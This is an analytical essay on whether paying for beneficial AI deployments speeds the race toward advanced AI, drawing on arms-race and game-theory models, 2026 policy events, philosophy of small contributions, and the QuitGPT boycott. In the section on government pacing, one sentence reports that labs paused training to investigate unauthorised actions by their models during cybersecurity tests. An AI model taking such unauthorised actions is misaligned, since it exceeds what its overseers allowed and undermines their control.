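Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (June 2023) that a careful AI company need not speed up AI much or add much hype, as long as it releases nothing more advanced than its competitors already have. He disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president and owned shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

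A commenter who wanted public campaigns to slow AI down disagreed. The commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence had shortened timelines by three to five months over the previous nine months, mostly by leading OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier. Karnofsky answered that one company's effect should be small when there are many players, since the others would feel plenty of competitive pressure without it. The commenter replied that there weren't many players, since almost nobody apart from OpenAI and Anthropic had released anything at that level.

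The Reuters report supports the commenter's account of how the release came about. But OpenAI's alternative was a launch about 15 weeks later, which limits how large the effect could have been, at least through ChatGPT. For AGI to arrive three to five months sooner as a result, nearly all of that head start would have to last, or it would have to grow. The commenter thought it would grow, as investment and talent arrived earlier and AI began to speed up its own development.

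Karnofsky doubted that releasing ChatGPT sped up AI much. He argued that existing AI companies had enough money to go at nearly full speed between ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that GPT-4 would have been just as impressive without a predecessor. If money and talent take a fixed number of months to arrive once people get excited, releasing ChatGPT three months earlier brings the whole process forward by three months. If investment instead depends on how good the best visible AI is, the early release stops mattering once GPT-4 is out. He expected the truth to be somewhere in between, and noted that ChatGPT had also made policymakers pay attention sooner, which might slow AI down.

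I find no way to get the commenter's figure without assuming the first of these almost completely.

ChatGPT also shows a gap in Karnofsky's rule about releasing nothing more advanced. Its model was barely ahead of one OpenAI was already selling to programmers, but ChatGPT still surprised the world because its free, simple chat window let ordinary people see what the model could do.

### DeepSeek's R1

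A second shock came on January 20, 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. It roughly matched OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model in mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it for free. DeepSeek had also said that the final training run for the model R1 was built on cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

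On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company. Many investors feared that AI companies would buy fewer chips if good models needed so few.

The companies didn't cut their spending. Within two weeks of the crash, Google announced about $75 billion of capital spending for 2025, up from about $52 billion in 2024, and Amazon announced about $100 billion, up from about $83 billion. Meta kept its plan to spend $60–65 billion, which it had published three days before the crash. By the summer, Nvidia's shares had passed their previous peak.

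R1 probably didn't cause most of these increases, since companies prepare such budgets over months, but it may have encouraged later ones. Cheaper AI attracts more users, and serving them takes more chips. A strong rival also gives companies a reason to spend more to stay ahead. DeepSeek published much of its method too, which other developers could copy without spending more. A fall in share prices is a poor guide to what happens to the race, because investors can decide that a company will earn less just as the company decides to spend more.

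DeepSeek published its training cost in December, a month before the crash in share prices, and released R1 a week before it. Share prices fell only after DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart. As with ChatGPT, specialists already knew the facts, but investors hadn't taken them in.

### What a beneficial project reveals

Someone planning a beneficial project can therefore ask whether its success would show investors or rivals a capability or market they don't yet know about. If investors and rivals have already taken that capability or market into account, the project affects the race mainly through the money it pays.

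Investors would learn very little in 2026 from one hospital using a language model to catch dangerous drug combinations, because they are already counting on many such customers. They would notice if those customers failed to appear, much as they noticed when OpenAI's revenue fell short in the autumn of 2026, but not if one hospital did.

Hardly anyone has priced in the possibility that an AI negotiator could help two governments settle a border dispute. Its customers might pay almost nothing, but every foreign ministry and many armed forces would want something similar. Forethought expects negotiation tools to have little effect on timelines because they are peripheral to core AI progress. That reason is weaker for a spectacular success than for a tool that a few hundred people use quietly.

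A health programme could also show investors that governments will pay for AI. Suppose a national health service pays $10 million a year for an AI system and finds that it saves far more than that. Investors who had doubted that governments would pay then put another $1 billion a year into AI, four months before they would have learned the same thing elsewhere. The programme would have brought forward about $330 million of investment, 33 times what it pays in a year. Compared with the industry's annual spending of $730 billion, that is a head start of about four hours, which shrinks as the industry grows. For a head start of a week, the news would have to attract about $42 billion a year over the same four months.

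The hardest part to judge is often whether investors would have learned the same thing soon anyway. For ChatGPT, they probably would have, within 15 weeks. Forethought expects the market to neglect some uses with few paying customers for years, and such a use might stay unknown for much longer. The projects that most need a push may therefore also reveal the most. But if companies have ignored a market because it is small, demonstrating it won't attract much money.

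Projects can also fail, which lowers investors' expectations. If investors think a pilot has an 80 percent chance of working, success raises their estimate by 20 points and failure lowers it by 80, so on average the two cancel out. A programme can be expected to raise investors' hopes only if investors were too pessimistic to begin with, as Christiano believes they were about language models in 2022, or if they hear about successes more often than failures. The second is quite likely, since developers advertise the hospitals where their models worked. Even when beliefs don't change on average, spending can rise if companies start new data centres after good news but don't abandon half-built ones after bad news.

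Habryka guesses that when a medical success attracts money to medical start-ups, each dollar would speed up AGI only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. The difference is probably smaller now that many start-ups pay frontier developers for the models they use. If a success led a frontier developer to train a larger model, that spending would count fully as money for AGI research.

The people running a project have some control over what it reveals. They can publish the results in a medical journal instead of announcing them at a developer's launch event, and report failures along with successes. They can also use an older or cheaper model where it does the job, so that the project doesn't advertise the newest one. But DeepSeek is a reason for caution here, because showing that cheap models are good enough can also persuade many more people to buy AI.

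## Whether rivalry fixes the speed of the race or amplifies small pushes

ChatGPT's success alarmed Google and changed its plans. But people who expect deployment to make no difference to the race often cite rivalry. They argue that AI companies, and the United States and China, race because each fears losing, and would race just as hard if no hospital ever used AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of this argument in 2024. As quoted in the post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he expects both governments to conclude that falling months behind could leave them behind permanently, which would make any agreement to hold back "extremely unstable".

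However, a company that fears losing has a strong reason to respond when its rival speeds up. Rivalry therefore fixes the speed of the race only if both companies already spend all they can and so cannot respond.

Even then, a hospital's payments make a difference unless the companies are short of chips rather than money. In December 2026 the leading developers are short of neither, since they have money in reserve and can still outbid other users for chips.

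### How a push grows

Suppose two companies set their budgets partly by watching each other. For every extra dollar that one spends, the other adds *b* dollars, where *b* is less than 1. Now revenue from hospitals leads the first company to spend $1 more. The second company responds with *b* dollars, the first answers that with *b* × *b* dollars, and so on. Together they end up spending an extra

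1 + *b* + *b*² + *b*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *b*)

| Response to each extra dollar (*b*) | Total extra spending | By the first company | By the second company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $2.00 | $1.33 | $0.67 |
| 0.8 | $5.00 | $2.78 | $2.22 |

If neither company responds to the other, the push stays the same size. A *b* of 0.5 doubles it, and a *b* of 0.8 multiplies it by five. These figures combine the effects on both companies. If the speed of the race depends only on the company in front, and the first company is ahead, a *b* of 0.8 multiplies the push by 2.8.

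An extra $1 billion a year of industry spending brings new capabilities forward by at most about 13 hours. If rivalry increases the extra spending to $5 billion, the shift is a little under three days. For a shift of a month, the $1 billion would have to grow to about $58 billion, which requires a *b* of 0.98.

The responses also take time. If each one takes a year and *b* is 0.8, the extra spending is only about three times the original push after three years.

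The model goes back to the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson, who described arms races with a pair of equations in 1919. If *x* and *y* are the two countries' stocks of arms, the first country's stock grows at the rate

*ky* − α*x* + *g*

Here *k* measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival's arms, α measures how much the cost of its own arms holds it back, and *g* represents any lasting grievance. The build-up stops when this rate is zero, at *x* = (*k*/α)*y* + *g*/α. So *b* is *k*/α, the strength of the reaction divided by the burden of the cost. *Some simple models of arms races* (Intriligator, 1964) restated the model in this form, with curves that give each side's preferred stock of weapons for any stock the other side might have. If *b* is above 1 for both countries, each response is larger than the one before, and the build-up continues until something outside the model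 stops it.

Richardson didn't specify exactly what his equations measure. Smith, in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that people can therefore apply them to many situations but can't test them without adding an interpretation. In AI, *b* could be measured using research budgets, chip orders or how early companies release their models, and its value might differ for each. The big technology companies have raised their spending together, but that doesn't reveal the size of *b*, because companies that expect the same growth in demand would do so even if they ignored each other.

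### When rivals hold back

Rivals can also respond to a push by slowing down. In Gan's model of three competing labs, each lab keeps its business unless a catastrophe happens, and one lab also wins a commercial prize. When the prize is worth more than three times one lab's business, a lab responds to a rival's small speed-up by speeding up too. Below that threshold, the lab slows down, because it is now less likely to win and gains less from extra effort. With four labs, the threshold is eight times.

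Gan's main example sets the prize at exactly three times, so labs don't respond to small changes and *b* is 0. This result follows from the values Gan chose and isn't a measurement. Labs do respond to larger changes. If one lab cuts capability research from 50 percent of its compute to almost nothing, the other two each cut theirs to 35 percent. The first lab's cut of about 50 percentage points therefore leads its rivals to cut another 30 points in total.

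If *b* is −0.5, a $1 push ends up as only 67 cents in total. Companies might behave like this when they can learn from each other's mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also wait while a rival experiments. A first hospital project is a good experiment for other developers to watch, but they can keep training stronger models while they wait to sell a product.

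Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe conditions under which rivalry does fix the speed. In their model, two firms each choose any speed from a complete pause to a maximum, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, both race at maximum speed. If it is high, racing at maximum speed is not stable, and the leader pauses to let safety catch up. At medium risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

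Deployment would have very different effects in these three cases. When both firms are racing at full speed, more alarm can't make them go faster, although more chips could presumably raise their top speed. When both firms go only as fast as safety research allows, extra money doesn't speed them up, but AI tools that help safety researchers would. At medium risk, a small push usually has no effect, but it could end both firms' restraint if it convinces one that the other is about to race.

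### What the loser gets

Countries face a similar choice in the model of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the think tank RAND. Two countries each choose a normal pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets a benefit *A*. The other gets a smaller benefit *B* from using AGI once it spreads. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost *c* from the added danger. Each country then does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, if

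(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

With the invented values *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.3, the left side is 12. If *c* is 10, both countries accelerate and each can expect 60, whereas each could expect 70 if both kept to the normal pace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best choice leaves both worse off. If *c* is 15, neither country gains by accelerating first, but each would accelerate if it expected the other to. They could then agree not to accelerate, provided each can check what the other is doing.

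When *c* is close to the dividing line, a small change can have a large effect. Suppose *c* is 12.1, so that the normal pace is stable. If a successful deployment raises the value of coming first from 100 to 101, the left side becomes 12.2 and both countries accelerate. But if it also raises *B* by one, their choice doesn't change. So AI benefits strengthen the incentive to race if only the leader enjoys them, but not if they reach every country.

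The same distinction matters in Gan's model. If the prize triples and each lab's own business stays the same, labs raise research from 50 to 95 percent of their compute, the most the model allows. If each lab's business triples in value instead, they cut research to about 8 percent, because they have more to lose in a catastrophe and less to gain by winning. A steady hospital business that several developers share might therefore slow the race. But Gan doesn't model hospital contracts, and a business worth three times as much would probably also attract new labs.

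Abraham and colleagues also consider what countries earn from ordinary AI before AGI arrives. Let *p* be the probability that AGI doesn't arrive in a given period. Let *C* be what a country earns in that period if both keep to the normal pace, and *F* what it earns by accelerating alone. If each country sticks to one pace until AGI arrives, the normal pace is stable when

*C* − *F* > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*)

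With the earlier values and a *c* of 10, if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each period, the normal pace has to earn only about 0.2 more per period than accelerating does. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn 2 more. Profitable, careful use of existing AI could therefore outweigh the temptation to race while AGI is far away, but would do less to offset it once AGI is close. If most of the money goes to whoever has the newest model, *F* rises and the effect reverses.

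The model assumes that both countries assess the benefits and dangers in the same way, which is doubtful for the United States and China. It also has only two speeds, so it can show when a push tips countries into a race but not how many days sooner AGI would come.

### Why a small effect on speed can hide a larger effect on danger

Competing companies also decide how to divide limited resources between speed and safety, a choice modeled in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In the model, spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes disaster less likely but delays AGI. If a fixed amount of money is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

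In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner but doesn't always make disaster more likely. Below a critical number of firms, a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI, and extra resources lower the risk of disaster once AGI arrives. Above that number, a firm expects AGI to do it more harm than good but races anyway, and extra resources raise the risk. Dziuda explains why a firm would still race in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work. She says a disaster would hurt the firm even if it had left the race, so it might as well try to win.

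Suppose a developer spends $8 billion on speed and $2 billion on safety, and a health programme brings it another $1 billion. If it splits the extra money equally between the two, it goes faster and also raises its safety share from 20 to about 23 percent. If it spends all the extra money on speed, the safety share falls to about 18 percent. The revenue is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the revenue alone whether the programme makes disaster more likely.

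Gan's model assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At the racing speed, finishing one day sooner adds about 0.07 percentage points to that chance, so finishing 13 hours sooner adds about 0.04 points. If every lab raises the share of compute it devotes to safety from 5 to 10 percent, the chance falls by 7.5 points, to 67.5 percent, even though the labs respond by doing more capability research, which shortens the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to about 17. A programme that moved labs even one-hundredth of the way from 5 to 10 percent would probably lower the chance of catastrophe by more than the 13 hours raise it.

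A programme could just as easily push labs in the other direction. If a success convinces managers that they must release their next model before a rival does, and they cut a few weeks of safety testing, the added danger could be much larger than one would expect from a shift of a few hours.

### A race without a finish line

In the Lawfare article *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026) reject the idea of a race between the United States and China. The race to the moon ended when someone landed there, but they see no comparable point at which a country wins in AI. Unless the leader uses its advantage to conquer or permanently disable its rival, the competition continues.

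Arbel and Tokson also argue that AI knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without revealing its methods. The release still showed that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Rivals can also train on a model's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson conclude that when American companies go faster, they often help their rivals catch up.

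Leaks also give the leader less reason to hurry. In Gan's model, a one-year lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against that rival by 2.5, but a four-month lead multiplies them by only 1.35. If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead and all of them would slow down.

The argument is weaker if AI can rapidly improve itself, because a lead of a few months could then become a large one. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and hardware limits to keep any such lead short. But METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI, which makes a large lead harder to rule out. Arbel and Tokson also acknowledge that leads in some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, last for decades.

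Governments that believe a race has a finish line will spend as though it does, even if it doesn't. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race can create one, because each country takes the other's investment as a threat and responds with more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the reaction model, officials who describe AI as a race raise *b*. A medical project that a government presents as a victory over China may therefore provoke a stronger response than the same project presented as medicine.

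### If governments set the pace

The events of 2026 make it harder to treat the speed of the race as fixed. On July 28, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The programmer Simon Willison lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the signers. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the signers were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

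The letter also supports part of the rivalry argument, since it describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports the same view among the labs. When Amodei called for slower development in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed the idea, according to Fudenberg and Koh. In the UChicago Harris article, Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies may want common rules out of self-interest, because such rules reduce the pressure to neglect safety. So companies may be willing to slow down together even if they can't do so separately.

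The companies' actions were less clear than their statements. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models during cybersecurity tests. Both were reportedly working on more powerful models at the time.

The US government's position is mixed too. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 made winning a global race its main goal. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". In November 2026 President Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. But the government had already intervened. Fortune (2026) reported in July that export controls had taken Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline for several weeks and that OpenAI was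 forced to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures restricted the use of finished models, not the training of new ones, and may even have freed some chips for research.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* made more detailed proposals in November. They include government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and the proposals are not law.

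The effect of deployment under a legal limit would depend on what the law restricts. If the law bars developers from reaching a given capability before a certain date, and they would otherwise reach it sooner, more deployment can't bring that capability forward while the law holds. Developers could still accumulate revenue and chips in the meantime, so progress might be faster once the limit ended.

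A required wait, by contrast, preserves a head start, because a developer that finishes a model 13 hours early can also start its wait 13 hours early. The wait is more than 100 times as long as the head start.

The common rule that Gan studies limits the share of compute that labs may use for capability research. More compute would still speed up research under such a rule, because labs could use the same share of a larger total. In Gan's model, 1 percent more compute shortens the most dangerous period by about 1.7 days when labs race and by about 2.6 days under the slowest common rule. A cap on total research compute would prevent this speedup.

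Secrecy and China would also complicate any of these limits. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can secretly build a lead before releasing a model. Quick deployment helps a little, because rivals and regulators can see sooner what a company has built. An American law would not bind Chinese developers, but it could still slow those who rely on copying American models.

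If political decisions affect the pace of AI development, deployment can also affect it by changing what voters and politicians want. Patients who benefit from AI might oppose a law that delays better models, while a well-publicised AI failure in a hospital might increase support for one. Suppose a popular health programme makes a law imposing a single 60-day wait 1 percentage point less likely to pass. On average, that brings the next generation of models forward by about 14 hours, slightly more than an extra $1 billion a year would.

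## When many small contributions add up

A hundred programmes that each add $1 billion a year to AI spending would together bring new capabilities forward by about seven weeks, yet the people running each one could truthfully say that theirs accounts for only 13 hours. Conjecture raises this problem about AI safety researchers in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, writing that if every one of them accepted making AI slightly more capable, "their marginal accelerations would quickly add up". It adds that any group can push AI forward without asking the others, so more groups will do it than should.

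The total effect depends on how many people contribute. If each researcher brings AGI forward by ten minutes, 1,000 researchers bring it forward by about a week, and 50 by about eight hours. Paul Christiano, whom Conjecture quotes, expected the total to be small because safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. That argument doesn't work for AI users because there are so many of them. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026).

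### Effects too small to notice

The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed such cases in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In his example, which Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells, bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's plate of beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but together the bandits still take all the lunches.

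If 100 bandits each take one bean from each of 100 plates of 100 beans, Glover concluded that we should count each bandit's harm as a fraction of the whole, rather than as zero. Each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm to each of 100 people, which is as bad as stealing one lunch. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) calls this Glover's Principle of Divisibility.

A $20 monthly chatbot subscription is like the single bean. It costs $240 a year, and if all of that adds to the industry's spending, the timeline-shift formula implies that new capabilities arrive about a hundredth of a second sooner, which nobody could notice. But 50 million such subscriptions would bring them forward by six and a half days.

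Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, agreed that tiny effects count but rejected giving everyone an equal share of the total. Suppose four people can rescue 100 trapped miners, and a fifth person could either join them or save ten other people elsewhere. Dividing 100 lives by five credits the fifth rescuer with 20, which seems better than ten. But the other four would have saved all the miners anyway, so if the fifth joins them, the ten people elsewhere die and no additional miners are saved. Similarly, a programme's share of AI spending doesn't show what would have happened without the programme.

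Parfit also thought it was a mistake to look only at single acts. In another of his cases, a thousand torturers each press a button that very slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference one button makes, but together the torturers cause severe pain. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. He was inclined to think that pain can get worse without anyone noticing, but since many people disagree, he preferred to base his argument on what the group does together.

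For AI, we don't need to settle whether pain can go unnoticed. A hundredth of a second almost certainly won't determine whether a safety measure is ready in time, but if it did, the result could be a catastrophe that everyone would notice. Parfit argues that a nuclear engineer should think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, even if the same chance of killing one person may not be worth thinking about.

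### The threshold sum

Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that many acts that seem to make no difference are gambles of this kind. His main example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases don't affect the butcher's orders, but now and then one leads to an order for another whole crate.

Investors might behave like the butcher. Suppose they ignore individual customers and react only when another *n* customers have signed up, and that they then put in enough money to match all *n*. A new customer who has no idea how full the current block is has a 1 in *n* chance of completing it. The expected effect is

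(1/*n*) × *n* = 1

or the same as if investors had reacted to that one customer directly. With blocks of 100,000 customers who each pay $240 a year, a new subscriber has a 1 in 100,000 chance of bringing in $24 million, which is worth $240 on average. The size of the block makes no difference.

Kagan then corrects a detail by noting that whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on the buyer's place in the queue. If 67 people buy chickens in a day, the butcher orders two crates, and would still have ordered two if any one of them, even the 50th, had not bought. If exactly 50 people buy, the second crate depends on every one of them. Kagan concedes an exception for someone who knows for certain that 66 others will buy a chicken that day, since that person knows a 67th purchase would change nothing.

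### When the chance is much smaller

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that Kagan's exception is much more common than Kagan thinks, because people can often tell that they are nowhere near a threshold. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month, so the purchase that crossed the threshold would lead to 5,000 more shirts. Buying a shirt would have an expected effect of one extra shirt only if the buyer had a 1 in 5,000 chance of making that purchase, and Budolfson says the chance is far lower.

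If Richard's sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 and fall between 14,000 and 16,000 about 95 percent of the time, the chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt is roughly 1 in 80 billion. Multiplying that by 5,000 shirts shows that buying one shirt leads to less than a ten-millionth of an extra shirt on average. But if his average sales were 18,000, the chance would be about 1 in 1,250, and buying one shirt would lead to four more on average. So a single purchase can matter much less than the average purchase when there is a buffer, and much more when sales are close to a threshold.

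Budolfson thinks the meat industry resembles Richard's business, since shops and wholesalers all keep some slack. McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, accept that one purchase needn't have the average effect. But they reply that a shopper who knows a shop throws some meat away still doesn't know how close the shop is to changing its order. They also argue that strong competition makes meat producers respond to small changes in demand, and that people who choose plant-based food influence what others buy.

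A buffer that keeps one person from making a difference may also keep a group from making one. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that the best reasons for an individual not to bother are often equally good reasons for a group not to bother. Richard's ordinary sales would have to rise by about 3,000 shirts before he printed more, so a club of 50 fans can't change his production any more than one fan can. What each person should do conflicts with what they should all do only when enough people would act together to get past the buffer.

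Julia Nefsky (2016) takes a different approach in *Featured Philosop-her*. She thinks an act can help bring about a result without making a difference to it. Roughly, it helps if the result might otherwise fail to come about because too few people did their part. So she thinks a voter can be right to feel that a vote for Hillary Clinton is real progress towards electing her, without thinking that it will decide the election. On this view, a hospital's subscription could help pay for the next frontier model even if the developer would have trained the same model without it. But this doesn't tell the hospital how much weight to give to helping, which it needs to know to compare helping with its patients' lives.

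### How large the buffers in AI are

Budolfson's objection depends on sales being predictable, and AI revenue isn't. OpenAI's annualised revenue shortfall in November 2026 was about $12.5 billion, equal to about 52 million $20-a-month subscriptions. In the bell-curve calculation, a single purchase has almost the average effect if the typical forecasting error is at least half the size of a block, the amount of revenue between one threshold and the next. If errors of $12.5 billion are typical, this holds for any block up to about $25 billion a year. A subscriber could count on being far from a threshold only if investors ignored changes even larger than that.

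Anthropic's cash reserves look more like Richard's spare shirts, except that money in a bank carries over, while Budolfson specifies that the paper shirts disintegrate after a month. The reserves therefore mostly delay the effect of a payment, unless Anthropic ends up with more money than it ever wants to spend.

A shortage of chips could be a stronger buffer. It resembles an example of Parfit's, in which a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart that will take it to thirsty men in the desert. The cart holds only a thousand pints, so if one more person adds a pint, a pint runs down the drain. Parfit says that someone who knows the cart is full has no reason to add more. Similarly, if no developer could get another chip at any price, money from a new hospital customer would not buy any more chips.

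Even then, customers as a whole make a difference. Once someone has poured in the extra pint, any one of the 1,001 people could have kept theirs without leaving the men thirstier, but if 200 had kept theirs, the cart would have left only four-fifths full. Similarly, one AI customer can leave during a shortage without any effect, but a fifth of them can't. In any case, frontier developers haven't reached such a limit, since they can still outbid other users for chips.

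### The QuitGPT boycott

A 2026 boycott of ChatGPT gave some idea of what many small decisions can do. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, activists started the campaign after records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political fund supporting President Trump. They also objected to the US immigration agency ICE using an OpenAI model to screen job applicants. When the article was published, about 17,000 people had pledged to cancel their subscriptions.

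The campaign grew much faster after February 28, when OpenAI announced an agreement to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Anthropic had just refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its models. Two days later, *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) reported that QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million participants. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* then reported more than 2.5 million, but this included people who had only shared news of the boycott on social media. In June, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) still described the campaign as growing.

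App data give a better idea of what people did. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. On February 28, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before. The number of people using it each day was only 2 percent lower than a week earlier. Worldwide, daily use rose by 3 percent that Monday.

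Claude reached first place in US app downloads, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Lee found that Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose 28 percent on February 27 and another 25 percent the next day. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger.

Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT*, calculated what a much bigger boycott would cost OpenAI. If ten million people left and 5 percent of them had been paying, the company would lose 500,000 subscriptions, worth about $10 million a month or $120 million a year. That is 0.4 percent of OpenAI's $30 billion revenue target. If all of that money disappeared from AI spending, new capabilities would arrive about an hour and a half later.

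Most of the $120 million would probably stay in the industry. QuitGPT's organisers recommended Claude and Google's Gemini, among other alternatives, because they wanted to punish OpenAI and had no objection to people using AI. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 69 paying ChatGPT users about what they would do if the price rose by 25 percent. About 20 percent said they would switch to a competitor, and 15 percent said they would stop using AI tools. If people who left because of the boycott made the same choices, the industry would lose about $50 million, and the delay would be around 40 minutes. The share who left AI altogether was probably smaller, since the campaign, unlike a price rise, encouraged people to switch.

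Switching can still affect total spending if one company needs the money more than another, as OpenAI did by December. Moving $120 million a year from OpenAI to Anthropic would then probably reduce their combined spending a little.

In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) called in September for a boycott of the whole technology, arguing that the leading developers were doing something dangerous and irreversible without the public's consent. People who followed this advice would take their money out of the industry instead of moving it to another developer, but giving up chatbots altogether would be a much bigger sacrifice than switching.

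On the website *Bleeding the Future*, QuitGPT's organisers also ask politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, a political fund they accuse of trying to destroy AI regulation. More than 50 organisations have joined them. If the campaign made a law requiring a single 60-day wait 1 percentage point more likely to pass, it would cause an average delay of about 14 hours. That is roughly nine times the delay that OpenAI losing 500,000 subscribers could cause, even if none of them went to a rival.

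### Who is making the choice

The size of the effect therefore depends on whose decision we consider. The table compares the payments from five decisions with the roughly $730 billion that the four big technology companies plan to spend in 2026. It assumes the payments are entirely new, continue every year and grow along with the industry. The last column assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic receive all the money and add it to their combined spending of about $130 billion.

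| Who decides | Payment per year | Share of $730 billion | Shift if the money is spread across the industry | Shift if OpenAI and Anthropic spend it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subscriber | $240 | 0.00000003% | 0.01 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| A charity with one AI project | $1 million | 0.0001% | 47 seconds | 4 minutes |
| A government department | $200 million | 0.03% | 2.6 hours | 15 hours |
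| A developer with a large programme of beneficial uses | $5 billion | 0.7% | 2.7 days | 15 days |
| A country that pays for 50 million people's subscriptions | $12 billion | 1.6% | 6.5 days | 5 weeks |

The $200 million is the size of the contract the Pentagon awarded Anthropic in 2025, according to Farrant. It was a single contract, so the real effect would be smaller than the table suggests. The $5 billion is a tenth of OpenAI's annualised revenue in November 2026. The charity and the country are invented, but ChatGPT also had 50 million paying users in February 2026. *The Inference Bottleneck* attributes about 66 percent of OpenAI's $25 billion in annualised revenue to ChatGPT. That is $16.5 billion, which would correspond to a shift of nine days, or almost seven weeks in the last column.

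The table leaves out higher chip prices, payments that only replace other payments, and new investment attracted by the revenue. The larger decisions are also more likely to have effects beyond the payments. For example, a government that signs up 50 million people might persuade a chipmaker that demand for AI will last, which one subscriber won't do.

A subscriber can reasonably use the first row. But even if one more patient makes no difference, a health minister can't conclude that a national programme makes none, because the minister decides for all the patients at once. Parfit extends this reasoning to people who could persuade a group to act together, and says that they should consider what the group could achieve.

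However, a larger decision usually brings larger benefits too. Suppose, for illustration, that each day by which advanced AI arrives sooner raises the chance of everyone dying by one in a million. With a world population of 8 billion, the country's 6.5 days would cause about 52,000 deaths on average, or one for about every $230,000 the country spends. A single subscriber's hundredth of a second would cause about a thousandth of a death, which is the same number of deaths per dollar.

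Under these assumptions, a health programme of any size does more good than harm if it saves at least one life for every $230,000 it pays to AI companies. With the figure from Gan's model, in which each day adds 0.07 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, it would have to save a life for about every $330. Knowing that a programme is small doesn't help us judge which figure is closer to the truth, and being small doesn't make a programme save more lives per dollar.

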